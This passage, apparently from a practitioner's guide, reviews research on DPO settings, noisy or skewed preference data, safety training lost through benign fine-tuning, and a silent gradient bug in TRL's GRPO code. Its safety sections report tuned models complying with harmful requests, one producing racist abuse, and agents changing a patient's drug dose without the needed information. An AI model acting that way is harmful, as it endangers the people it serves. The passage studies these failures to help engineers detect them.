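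A regret of 0 means the rule picked the best setting in the grid, and 1 means it picked the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret across the five model sizes of 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests, 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 on all eleven. For the smallest model, this rule picked the worst setting in the grid for chat.

One problem is that losses from runs with different values of $\beta$ can't be compared directly, because $\beta$ appears inside the loss. Suppose two runs end with the same model, which has widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers by 30 units of log-probability. With $\beta = 0.01$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.55. With $\beta = 0.04$ it is $-\log\sigma(1.2)$, or 0.26. The second run's loss is about half the first's, although the models are identical.

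That does not explain everything, because the validation loss was still unreliable when the researchers compared only runs with the same $\beta$. The correlation between a low loss and a good score on all eleven tests ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the size of the model. TRL also logs the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, which does not depend on the scale of $\beta$ in this way. This share tracked the test scores closely for the two smallest models (correlations of 0.95 and 1.00) but not for the three larger ones (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11).

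Validation loss looked more useful in an earlier search by the same team. They had a program propose 20 combinations for each model size, over a wider range, to lower the loss. The runs with the lowest loss had an average regret of only 0.16 on the fixed-answer tests, but 0.39 on chat. At 4 billion parameters, the lowest-loss run came first on the fixed-answer tests and 16th of 19 on chat. An engineer building a chat assistant could have checked the loss and a multiple-choice benchmark, found both excellent, and still chosen a run that ranked near the bottom on chat.

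The best settings in the main grid also differed between the two kinds of test. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for fixed answers was $4\times10^{-6}$, ten times the best rate for chat. The rankings of settings were mostly similar across the chat tests but had little in common across the fixed-answer tests. Arithmetic and common sense are different abilities, so this is not a fault in the tests, but it means that a paper's "best" setting is known to be best only for what the paper measured.

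### Copying a published setting

Settings did not carry over reliably from one model to another. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared combinations by chat score at each size. The two smallest models ranked them similarly, and so did the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, so combinations that worked well for a small model tended to work badly for a large one. Settings did not always carry over better between models closer in size. On all eleven tests together, the best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion one (a regret of 0.997), while the best for the 0.6-billion model did tolerably at 8 billion (a regret of 0.29). Rankings also differed between model families of the same size, with a correlation of −0.40 between Qwen3 and Llama at 8 billion parameters.

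Changing the dataset did as much damage. The researchers repeated the nine runs with 60,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that was best with the first dataset was the worst of the nine with UltraFeedback, and vice versa. One likely reason is the number of updates. With the same batch size, one pass takes 469 steps over UltraFeedback and 2,031 over the larger dataset, so a higher learning rate may have made up for the shorter run. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its content, but this matters little to the engineer, because her own data will differ from the published dataset in both.

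Suppose an engineer copies a learning rate and a $\beta$ from the appendix of a good paper, and the run finishes with a lower loss than it started with. Her log can't show the regret from these settings, because regret compares her model with models she never trained. Even if she holds out some preference pairs, the validation loss may favour the wrong run. To find out whether the new model is worse than the one she started with, she has to compare their answers side by side. She would learn more from short trial runs on her own model and data than from the paper's appendix.

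Better knowledge of the theory would not have given her the right numbers. The researchers understood DPO well and still used about 8,450 hours of processor time on training runs to find out which settings worked. The experiments did not compare engineers who know the theory with engineers who don't, and the combinations in a grid are not a sample of what engineers choose. The grid does measure how much worse the results get when a setting is left unchecked, and this applies equally to an expert who copies the same numbers.

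### Where the defaults did well

Other researchers found TRL's defaults hard to beat. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models that score answers to legal questions. The models should give good scores to answers that the supplied documents support, and to refusals when the documents do not contain the answer. The researchers trained adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B and tested them on 373 pairs from a general benchmark of this skill.

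Before DPO, the model ranked 56.8% of those pairs correctly. After DPO with $\beta$ at TRL's default of 0.1, it ranked 73.7% correctly. A $\beta$ of 0.2 gave 72.9%, 0.05 gave 71.8%, and 0.01 gave 70.1%. The default of three passes through the data also gave the best result. The worst setting in the sweep, a learning rate five times the chosen one, still reached 69.4%. On this task, an engineer could have picked almost any of the values tested and got most of the benefit.

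The differences between these runs are small, however. The best and worst $\beta$ differ by about 13 of the 373 pairs, with one run each, and the researchers chose their settings on the same pairs they report results for. The test is also lenient, because it measures whether the model gives the better of two existing answers a higher probability, which is almost exactly what the DPO loss trains. A model can pass it and still write bad answers, and Franzone and colleagues did not test the answers it writes.

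The settings mattered even less in Feng and Yang (2026), *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. The preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one. Accuracy was 89.72% with $\beta = 0.1$, 89.75% with 0.2 and 89.69% with 0.5. A fourfold increase in the learning rate lowered accuracy by about 0.14 points. Using adapters instead of full training had a larger effect, lowering accuracy after DPO by about 1.6 points.

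The task itself explains much of this. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model in it. With two possible labels, and probability $p$ for the correct one, it becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

which for $\beta = 1$ is simply $-\log p$, the loss of supervised fine-tuning. Other values of $\beta$ change how strongly the loss reacts to each example, but they leave the target the same. Nor is there a third label to which probability could escape, so likelihood displacement cannot occur. An insurance assistant can give an unlimited number of answers, and its engineer should take little comfort from GPT-2.

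### Learning rates a hundredfold apart

An engineer will not find a typical learning rate in recent papers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, applied a form of DPO to individual segments of mathematical reasoning and code, and used the same learning rate for eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used a rate a hundred times higher to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference goal after another.

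| Source | Weights trained | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Batch | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL's defaults | All | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8 per device | 3 |
| Lu and colleagues | No adapters in the list of settings | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 (0.3 at 32 billion) | 128 | 4 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, best on all tests | All, apparently | $4\times10^{-7}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 128 | 1 |
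| Feng and Yang, best run | All | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.2 | 128 | 6 |
| Franzone and colleagues | Adapters | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 16 | 3 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Adapters | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.3 | 8 or 32 | 1 |

Adapters account for some of the spread, since Hugging Face advises a learning rate about ten times higher with adapters than without. Even two adapter rates are not directly comparable, because the software multiplies an adapter's contribution by a scaling factor. That factor is 2 in the legal study and 4 in the work of Bhandari and colleagues, so the same learning rate would move the two models by different amounts. Model size accounts for some of the rest. In the Qwen3 grid, the best rate at 1.7 billion parameters was 20 times the best rate at 14 billion.

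An engineer can easily make the mistake of copying a learning rate from an adapter paper into a script that trains the whole model. Mahadik and colleagues came close to testing this by accident. In their earlier search, the 1.7-billion-parameter run with the lowest validation loss had a learning rate of $4.7\times10^{-5}$, nearly the adapter rate in the last row of the table. That run came 16th of 18 on the chat tests, so an engineer who had made the mistake and then checked the validation loss would have been wrongly reassured.

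### Labels that are wrong at random

The preference file can be at fault even if every setting is right. The simplest fault is a reversed label, which puts the better answer in the column for rejected ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed a random share of the pairs, ran DPO for two passes, and compared the result with a model trained on the original labels. A reward model judged the answers to 2,000 prompts, and a win rate of 50% would mean no damage. Averaged over three runs, the win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the pairs reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed.

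On the Elo scale, those losses are about 29 and 111 points. Reversing three in ten labels seems to have done less harm than the worst settings in the Qwen3 grid, though the comparison is rough because the models, prompts and judges differ.

The DPO loss suggests why the damage at 10% is modest. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the model cannot tell which ones. The average loss is then lowest when

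$$\beta\times\text{gap} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.85 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The best gap shrinks but still points the right way until half the labels are wrong. A large model can do worse than this, because over several passes it can memorise individual pairs, including the wrong ones.

The paper's proposed loss, which weights each pair by its estimated reliability, avoided the damage. Models trained with it on data with 10% and 30% of the pairs reversed had win rates of 53.4% and 55.1% against plain DPO trained on the original labels. This suggests that plain DPO had not made the best of those labels. However, the judge was again a model, and random reversals are easier to correct than the errors of tired or careless annotators, who tend to make mistakes on the same kinds of question.

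Some noisy preference data does no visible harm. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without judging either one. Some of those labels must be wrong, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3's average score on eleven benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an openly documented model whose makers had used GPT-4o to pick the preferred answers.

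The same researchers also reversed every pair in a preference file. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they trained it to prefer the weaker model's answers, the average fell to 63.2 instead. An engineer who had swapped the two columns by mistake would have lowered the model's average by 0.7 points, too little to notice without a careful comparison.

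### Differences that nobody meant to teach

Consistent differences between preferred and rejected answers are more dangerous, because DPO extends them far beyond anything in the file. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used an average of 5.9 per answer. They then trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer had three and the rejected answer had two.

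| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards the three headings in the examples. With DPO, it learned that more headings were better and ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The researchers deliberately created this difference between the preferred and rejected answers, but an ordinary preference file may well contain one that its makers never noticed. If the annotators at the insurance company slightly favour answers that open with an apology, the assistant may learn to apologise in every paragraph.

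Length is a common difference of this kind, and Franzone and colleagues found it in their own legal data. In 610 of their 1,220 pairs, the preferred response was a full answer averaging 94 tokens and the rejected one was a refusal of 11 tokens. In another 347, the preferred response was a refusal of 12 tokens and the rejected one was an unsupported answer of 104. The labels followed a sensible rule, and when other models rejudged the answers, the preference reversed in only 1.2% of the pairs. But DPO on these pairs raised the model's accuracy on legal test pairs only slightly, from 59.3% to 61.9%.

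They then had a model rewrite the short answers to match the long ones, and the gain rose to 22.5 points. That figure overstates the effect of length, because they rewrote the test pairs in the same way, which made the training data more like the test. The rewriting also turned many of the rejected refusals into confident, made-up answers, which changed the type of error as well as the length of the answer. On the general benchmark, which they did not rewrite, a model trained on general pairs and the original legal pairs scored 73.7%, and one trained with the rewritten legal pairs instead scored 72.7%.

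A preference file can also be too narrow. Bhandari and colleagues trained their model only on pairs in which the less harmful answer was preferred, then tested it on held-out pairs about helpfulness. The model moved towards the more helpful answer in 38% of them, where 50% would mean no overall change. Training in turn on two overlapping goals, following instructions and being honest, improved both. These figures are based on the probabilities the model assigns to existing answers, so they don't measure how its own writing changed.

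An engineer who proofreads the pairs one at a time will miss these patterns, because they appear only across the whole file. She could find a length difference by averaging the token counts in each column, but she would have to suspect a habit of apologising before she could find it.

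## Experiments on safety training lost by accident

Tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training file, because it adjusts weights that the model uses for every request. The insurance engineer's file holds questions about premiums and claims, so she has no obvious reason to test whether her assistant still refuses to write a threatening letter.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with ordinary answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Most later experiments have also used SFT rather than preference tuning, but they still matter to someone who runs DPO because SFT usually comes first.

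### Everyday data, harmful requests

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used versions of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets without safety-related questions, each with 14,624 examples. They trained for five passes through the data and repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. After each pass, they gave the model 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another model judged whether it had complied. Compliance rose substantially for both models and both datasets.

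It is unclear what these models lost. Fraser and colleagues describe them as instruction-tuned, but the names of the checkpoints they link to lack the word "Instruct", which Meta and Mistral use in the names of their chat models. If these were the raw models, part of the rise may come from models learning to answer requests at all. The same doubt applies to their result that training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage.

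A follow-up from the same laboratory, Canada's National Research Council, started from chat models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used TRL to train adapters on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science (ARC). They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to spot unsafe content, flagged as harmful. For each task, it shows the most accurate version, which an engineer would probably keep.

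| Model | Before tuning | After mathematics | After science with reasoning | After multiple-choice science | After yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model usually became safer. The two alarming figures, 48.7 and 35.8, are probably false alarms. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault in an assistant but is different from becoming unsafe.

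Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. If DPO follows the same pattern, which nobody has shown, an engineer who has learned from the DPO experiments to stop early could stop before safety recovers. SFT does not always follow this pattern, since harmfulness in the study by Fraser and colleagues rose or stayed high as training went on.

### Why one safety test can mislead

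Fraser and colleagues were surprised by how much a single score after tuning depends on chance. In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests after four passes over Dolly with one seed and 82% after the same training with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Scores also varied when they tested the same finished model repeatedly, and this variation was larger for tuned models than for untuned ones. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one tuned model rebuked the user in one run and produced racist abuse in another.

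Untuned models have this problem too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. Sampling at temperature zero, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next token, reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

The wording of the judge's instructions adds more uncertainty. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judging model twelve differently worded sets of instructions for assessing DeepSeek V3's answers. The share it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. An engineer who reworded her judge's instructions between the pre-tuning and post-tuning tests could therefore measure a false safety loss or miss a real one.

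Even with the same judge, safety results can depend on which questions are asked. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, its rate of harmful answers was well below the original rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on another benchmark. Results can also depend on how safety is defined. During training on Alpaca, the smallest Llama model complied with more requests while Llama Guard flagged fewer of its answers. This is possible because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful help.

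Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained adapters for Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They registered their main predictions in advance, ran the training with three seeds, and checked an automatic judge against people. After training, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers to 291 harmful prompts, up from 5.2%. They detected no change in English, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem. The Korean rate still reached about 18% when they left out the Korean training examples.

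Native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which model had written them. For one of the three training runs, the rise was 14.1 percentage points according to the classifier, but 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 according to the three readers. One of the researchers, also reading blind, found increases in two smaller samples, but these could have been due to chance. The damage was probably real, but the classifier overestimated it.

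Comparing scores from before and after tuning does not cancel this kind of error. After tuning, the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 points, which suggests it was reacting partly to the answers' new style. To find out how much of a rise is real, the engineer has to read some of the flagged answers herself or have someone who knows the language read them.

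### Whether the tuning method matters

Adapters are one of several methods that need less computing power than full training. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, adds small matrices to the model's weights, and IA³ learns numbers that scale the model's internal signals. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model unchanged and learn artificial tokens to put in front of the user's text.

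The study trained models on two public sets of harmless conversations and tested 235 tuned models with 330 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The average safety score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the results differed widely between tuning methods. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve safety or improve it slightly, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. P-Tuning, one of the prompt-based methods, lowered the average score in all eleven categories of harm.

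The starting model mattered too. Gemma began with a score of 92 and was the only model with a significant average decline. Llama began at 94 and stayed fairly stable. Mistral began at 55, and its results varied most. The number of passes and the learning rate had no consistent effect on safety. However, the researchers had first removed 29 models that crashed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation, which may have excluded some of the worst settings from the comparison.

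The ranking of methods is reassuring for most engineers because they already use LoRA, which accounted for 96% of the nearly 50,000 adapter configurations that Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face. But LoRA does not guarantee that safety training will survive, since Nikkumbh and colleagues used it too. The comparison also leaves out full training, which TRL's quick-start script uses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that models complied with more than half of the harmful prompts in the same benchmark after full training on just 100 harmless examples. The models and procedures differed, so the gap between the two results does not measure the effect of full training.

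### How harmless data could do this

One simple explanation is that safety behaviour is fragile, so any change to the weights damages it. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this by adding random changes to Tiny Aya's weights, matching the size of the training changes in each part of the model. These random changes hardly affected the share of Korean answers that were flagged, whereas the real training had raised it by 14 points, so the direction of the change must matter.

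Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked that direction through a training run. They treat a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. If $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_t$ the position after $t$ steps, and $V$ the line from the starting model to a version known to be unsafe, then

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}\right\rangle$$

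measures how far training has carried the model along that line. During training of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, $p$ rose steadily to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. An engineer who tested this model early in the run and found it nearly as safe as before could have been badly wrong about the finished version.

The overlap with the unsafe direction may be partly an artefact of the training method. Wang and colleagues used SFT for both the harmless training and the unsafe version of the model, but used DPO for the safe version they made for comparison. Two SFT runs may move a model in similar directions whatever data they use. However, moving the weights along $V$ did make the model less safe, so the direction does not only reflect the training method.

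A second explanation concerns how models learn to refuse. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with the same few words. They theorize that models learn stock refusals quickly, and later training easily overwrites them, because these refusals have little connection with the rest of the model's language. They gave three untuned models safety training, using either stock refusals or explanations specific to each request, and then trained them further on harmless data. These are the percentages of harmful answers at each stage.

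| Model and type of safety training | After safety training | After further harmless training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted explanations | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B, stock refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fitted explanations | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |

Both models ended safer with fitted explanations than with stock refusals, but they had also started safer, and the rise was about the same with either type of training. The third model's results fit the theory better, with a rise of 26 points after fitted explanations and 38 after stock refusals. The researchers gave all three models only brief safety training, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about models that a large company has trained to refuse.

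The type of harmless example may also matter. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that teaching a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse can make it refuse less in general, whereas ordinary harmless data did only modest damage.

### What changes with preference tuning

There is less evidence on preference tuning, but it is more encouraging. Taraghi and colleagues ran both DPO and SFT, and the average change in safety differed by less than 2 points between the two methods. The change varied much less across the DPO models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, against 9.9 for SFT. However, they could not run DPO on Gemma, the model with the worst decline, which may partly explain why the DPO results varied less.

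Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards may weaken safety training even less. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or code, mostly with GRPO, stayed at least as safe while getting better at the task. Half of the reinforcement-learning models in their comparison started from versions without general chat training, and those versions probably had less safety training to lose.

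Their theory starts from the formula for the best model, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by $w = e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The change in the probability of a safe answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

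The covariance on the right is zero if reward and safety are unrelated. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. A program that checks sums gives no reward to either a refusal or a harmful answer, so the refusal rate stays at 90%. A reward model for helpfulness might score the harmful answer one point higher than the refusal. The refusal rate would then fall to 55% with $\beta = 0.5$ and almost to zero with $\beta = 0.1$.

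However, the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Accidental damage in SFT comes from that sharing, so the theory cannot rule out such damage. The formula also requires a KL penalty, which TRL's default settings for GRPO leave out.

### An experiment in which safety lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety can survive preference tuning. An agent is a model that acts through software tools instead of only writing answers. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which another model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose.

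All four open chat models that Plaut tested were unsafe from the start, though Plaut had expected them to become unsafe only during DPO for helpfulness. Given the request about the diabetes drug, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. Plaut therefore used DPO to train the models first for safety and then for helpfulness, with the safety-trained model as the reference model in the second stage. After the first stage, Qwen asked for the missing dose.

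He measured how much of the safety gain survived as

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where each $S$ is the average safety score after that training. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had wiped out the gain, and 1 that it had done no harm. The average was 0.84, both with $\beta = 0.05$ and with TRL's default of 0.1. For individual models it ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

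Plaut tested the models on tasks held out of training, repeated the runs with three seeds, and always used a different judge from the one that had scored the training data. He trained only adapters because he lacked the memory for full training.

Another possible explanation is that safety survived because the helpfulness training that followed was too weak to change the models much. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out, and his results from the reverse order give it some support. When he trained for helpfulness first and safety second, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived. Both orders left the models close to where safety training alone had put them, as we would expect if safety training was much stronger than helpfulness training.

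There is also a reason to expect real persistence in this setting. These are typical scores for different kinds of behaviour in ToolEmu.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task in an unsafe way | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

An agent that has learned to ask before acting already gets 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training creates little incentive to drop the habit. A chat model gets nothing for helpfulness when it refuses a harmful request, so any training that rewards answering discourages refusal. In Plaut's training data, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated, which is roughly the condition under which Cho and colleagues' formula predicts no loss of safety. The match is loose because the formula concerns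 the answers of the model being trained, and most of Plaut's data came from other models.

The two stages of training were also unusually alike, with the same tasks in the same format. By contrast, someone who trains a chat model on Dolly is using text unlike the examples that taught the model to refuse. The safety training was also recent, and Plaut had done it specifically for these tasks.

DPO itself seems a weaker explanation. The reference model restrains the tuned one, but Plaut points out that it did so equally in the first stage, when the models changed a great deal. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO lowered refusal rates even though the preference data favoured refusals. No published study has compared SFT and DPO by training the same safe model on the same harmless material, in chat and in agent tasks, so it is not yet known how much each difference contributes.

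The chat experiments are the closer match for the insurance assistant as long as it only answers questions. If the company lets it change policies or pay claims, Plaut's first result becomes more urgent, because the models he downloaded took unsafe actions even before he tuned them.

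## Records of silent errors in training software

The experiments so far rested on the assumption that the training software did what its manual describes, which isn't always true. An engineer can choose sensible settings, prepare a clean file and still train her model towards the wrong target because of a wrong line of code in the library.

### One wrong ratio in TRL

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in TRL's GRPO tool. The fault, called 6594 after the number of a pull request (a proposed code change), was in an optional correction for the KL-gradient error that Tang and Munos found.

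The penalty at the answer's $t$-th token should be $\rho_t k_t$, where $k_t$ is the estimate $k_3$ for that token and $\rho_t$ is its probability ratio from the GRPO formula. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the same weight. TRL also has a separate option that affects the reward part of the loss. It replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer of $T$ tokens,

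$$\bar\rho = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\Big),$$

which often makes training steadier. When a user turned on both options, the program multiplied the penalties by $\bar\rho$ too. There was no error message, because PyTorch, the software underneath, automatically stretches a single number across a whole row.

The loss looked normal because the two versions usually have the same value and differ only in their gradients. By default, TRL makes one update per batch of answers, so $\rho_t$ and $\bar\rho$ are both 1 when the program computes the loss.

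Let $u_t$ be the logarithm of how much likelier the tuned model makes token $t$ than the reference model does, so that $k_t = u_t + e^{-u_t} - 1$. Call the number that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ the push against the token; a positive push lowers its probability. With the correct ratio, $\rho_t$ contributes $k_t$ to the push and the estimate itself contributes $1-e^{-u_t}$. These add up to $u_t$, so the penalty pushes against each token in proportion to its own drift. With $\bar\rho$, the push is

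$$\bar k + 1 - e^{-u_t},$$

where $\bar k$ is the average of $k_t$ over the whole answer.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. The tuned model makes one of them four times as likely as the reference model does, and leaves the probabilities of the other 99 unchanged.

| Version | Push against the drifted token | Push against each other token | Average KL in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.750 | 0 | 0.0064 |
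| Correction as intended | 1.386 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Correction as programmed | 0.756 | 0.006 | 0.0064 |

A user who turned on the correction therefore got almost none of it. The missing 0.63 went into small pushes against 99 tokens that had not drifted.

An April 2026 copy of Hugging Face's trainer file, *grpo_trainer.py*, still contains the fault, which confirms the core of Bajaj's account. However, Bajaj's formula divides by the token's probability under the reference model and averages the ratios directly, whereas the code divides by the token's probability when it was generated and averages the logarithms of the ratios. Bajaj also overstates the fault's reach by claiming that it affected any GRPO run that used the whole-answer ratio. In the code, it has an effect only if the user also turns on the correction and sets $\beta$ above zero.

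Hugging Face's listed defaults set $\beta$ to zero, use per-token ratios and leave the correction off. A user had to change all three settings to trigger the error. It could therefore affect an engineer who had read enough to distrust the usual penalty, but not one who ran the standard script without understanding it.

According to Bajaj, a contributor noticed the fault by comparing TRL's code with the formula that DeepSeek had published. Bajaj writes that loss, rewards and benchmark scores all looked healthy in affected runs, but shows no such run, and nobody knows how many runs were affected. For long answers, the fault was probably about as harmful as leaving the correction off, and the harm from leaving it off ranged from slight to serious in the experiments on KL estimates. A programmer could have exposed the fault by working out the gradient for a two-token answer by hand, but a test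 that compared only the value of the loss would have missed it.

### What the repair logs of two libraries contain

In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied repairs to two libraries that TRL uses: Hugging Face's Transformers, which loads and runs the models, and vLLM, which can generate answers faster. They searched 6,204 code changes from 2024 for words such as "fix" and "bug", then read the matches and identified 313 genuine repairs, 230 in Transformers and 83 in vLLM.

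| Cause of the bug | Repairs | Program crashed | Program ran but gave wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of another component's functions | 114 | 65 | 40 |
| Algorithm programmed incorrectly | 95 | 42 | 46 |
| Incompatible versions of functions | 37 | 27 | 8 |
| Wrong data types | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| All other causes | 51 | 24 | 22 |
| Total | 313 | 169 | 120 |

The other 24 bugs mostly wasted time or memory. The 120 silent errors in the last column make up 38% of the total, with a share of 37% in Transformers and 43% in vLLM. The share depends heavily on the cause. Only 22% of version conflicts were silent, because a call to a function that no longer exists usually stops the program. Incorrectly programmed algorithms, the group the TRL fault would belong to, were silent in 48% of cases, because a wrong formula still produces a number.

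Many of the 120 bugs had nothing to do with training. One vLLM bug, for example, could make generated text wrong when the maximum length was not a multiple of an internal block size. The study also leaves out TRL, so its percentages describe the kinds of bugs in these libraries, not the share of tuning runs that go wrong.

The libraries' own tests caught few of the recorded bugs. Of the 230 in Transformers, tests had failed for only 14 when the bug entered the code. That 6% understates how well the tests work, because a bug that a test stops before release usually needs no later repair. Jiang and colleagues could rerun the tests for 139 of the bugs and see why they had missed them. For 45, no test ran the faulty function. For 58, tests ran the function but not under the conditions that caused the error, often because they tried only one combination of options. For the other 36, a test ran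 the faulty lines but did not check for the resulting error.

Comparing two libraries does not always help. About a fifth of vLLM's tests compare different implementations, often using output from Transformers as the standard, and Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM could inherit errors this way. The TRL fault nearly spread in a similar way. Liger-Kernel, a separate library of faster routines that TRL can call, correctly multiplied each token's penalty by that token's own ratio. A contributor noticed that the two libraries disagreed, assumed TRL's version was right, and proposed changing Liger-Kernel and its tests to match.

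### Faults from a practitioner's own runs

Repair logs leave out mistakes in the code that users write around a library. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recorded many such mistakes from training models on one or a few GPUs. The book covers reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, so its cases apply more directly to GRPO than to DPO.

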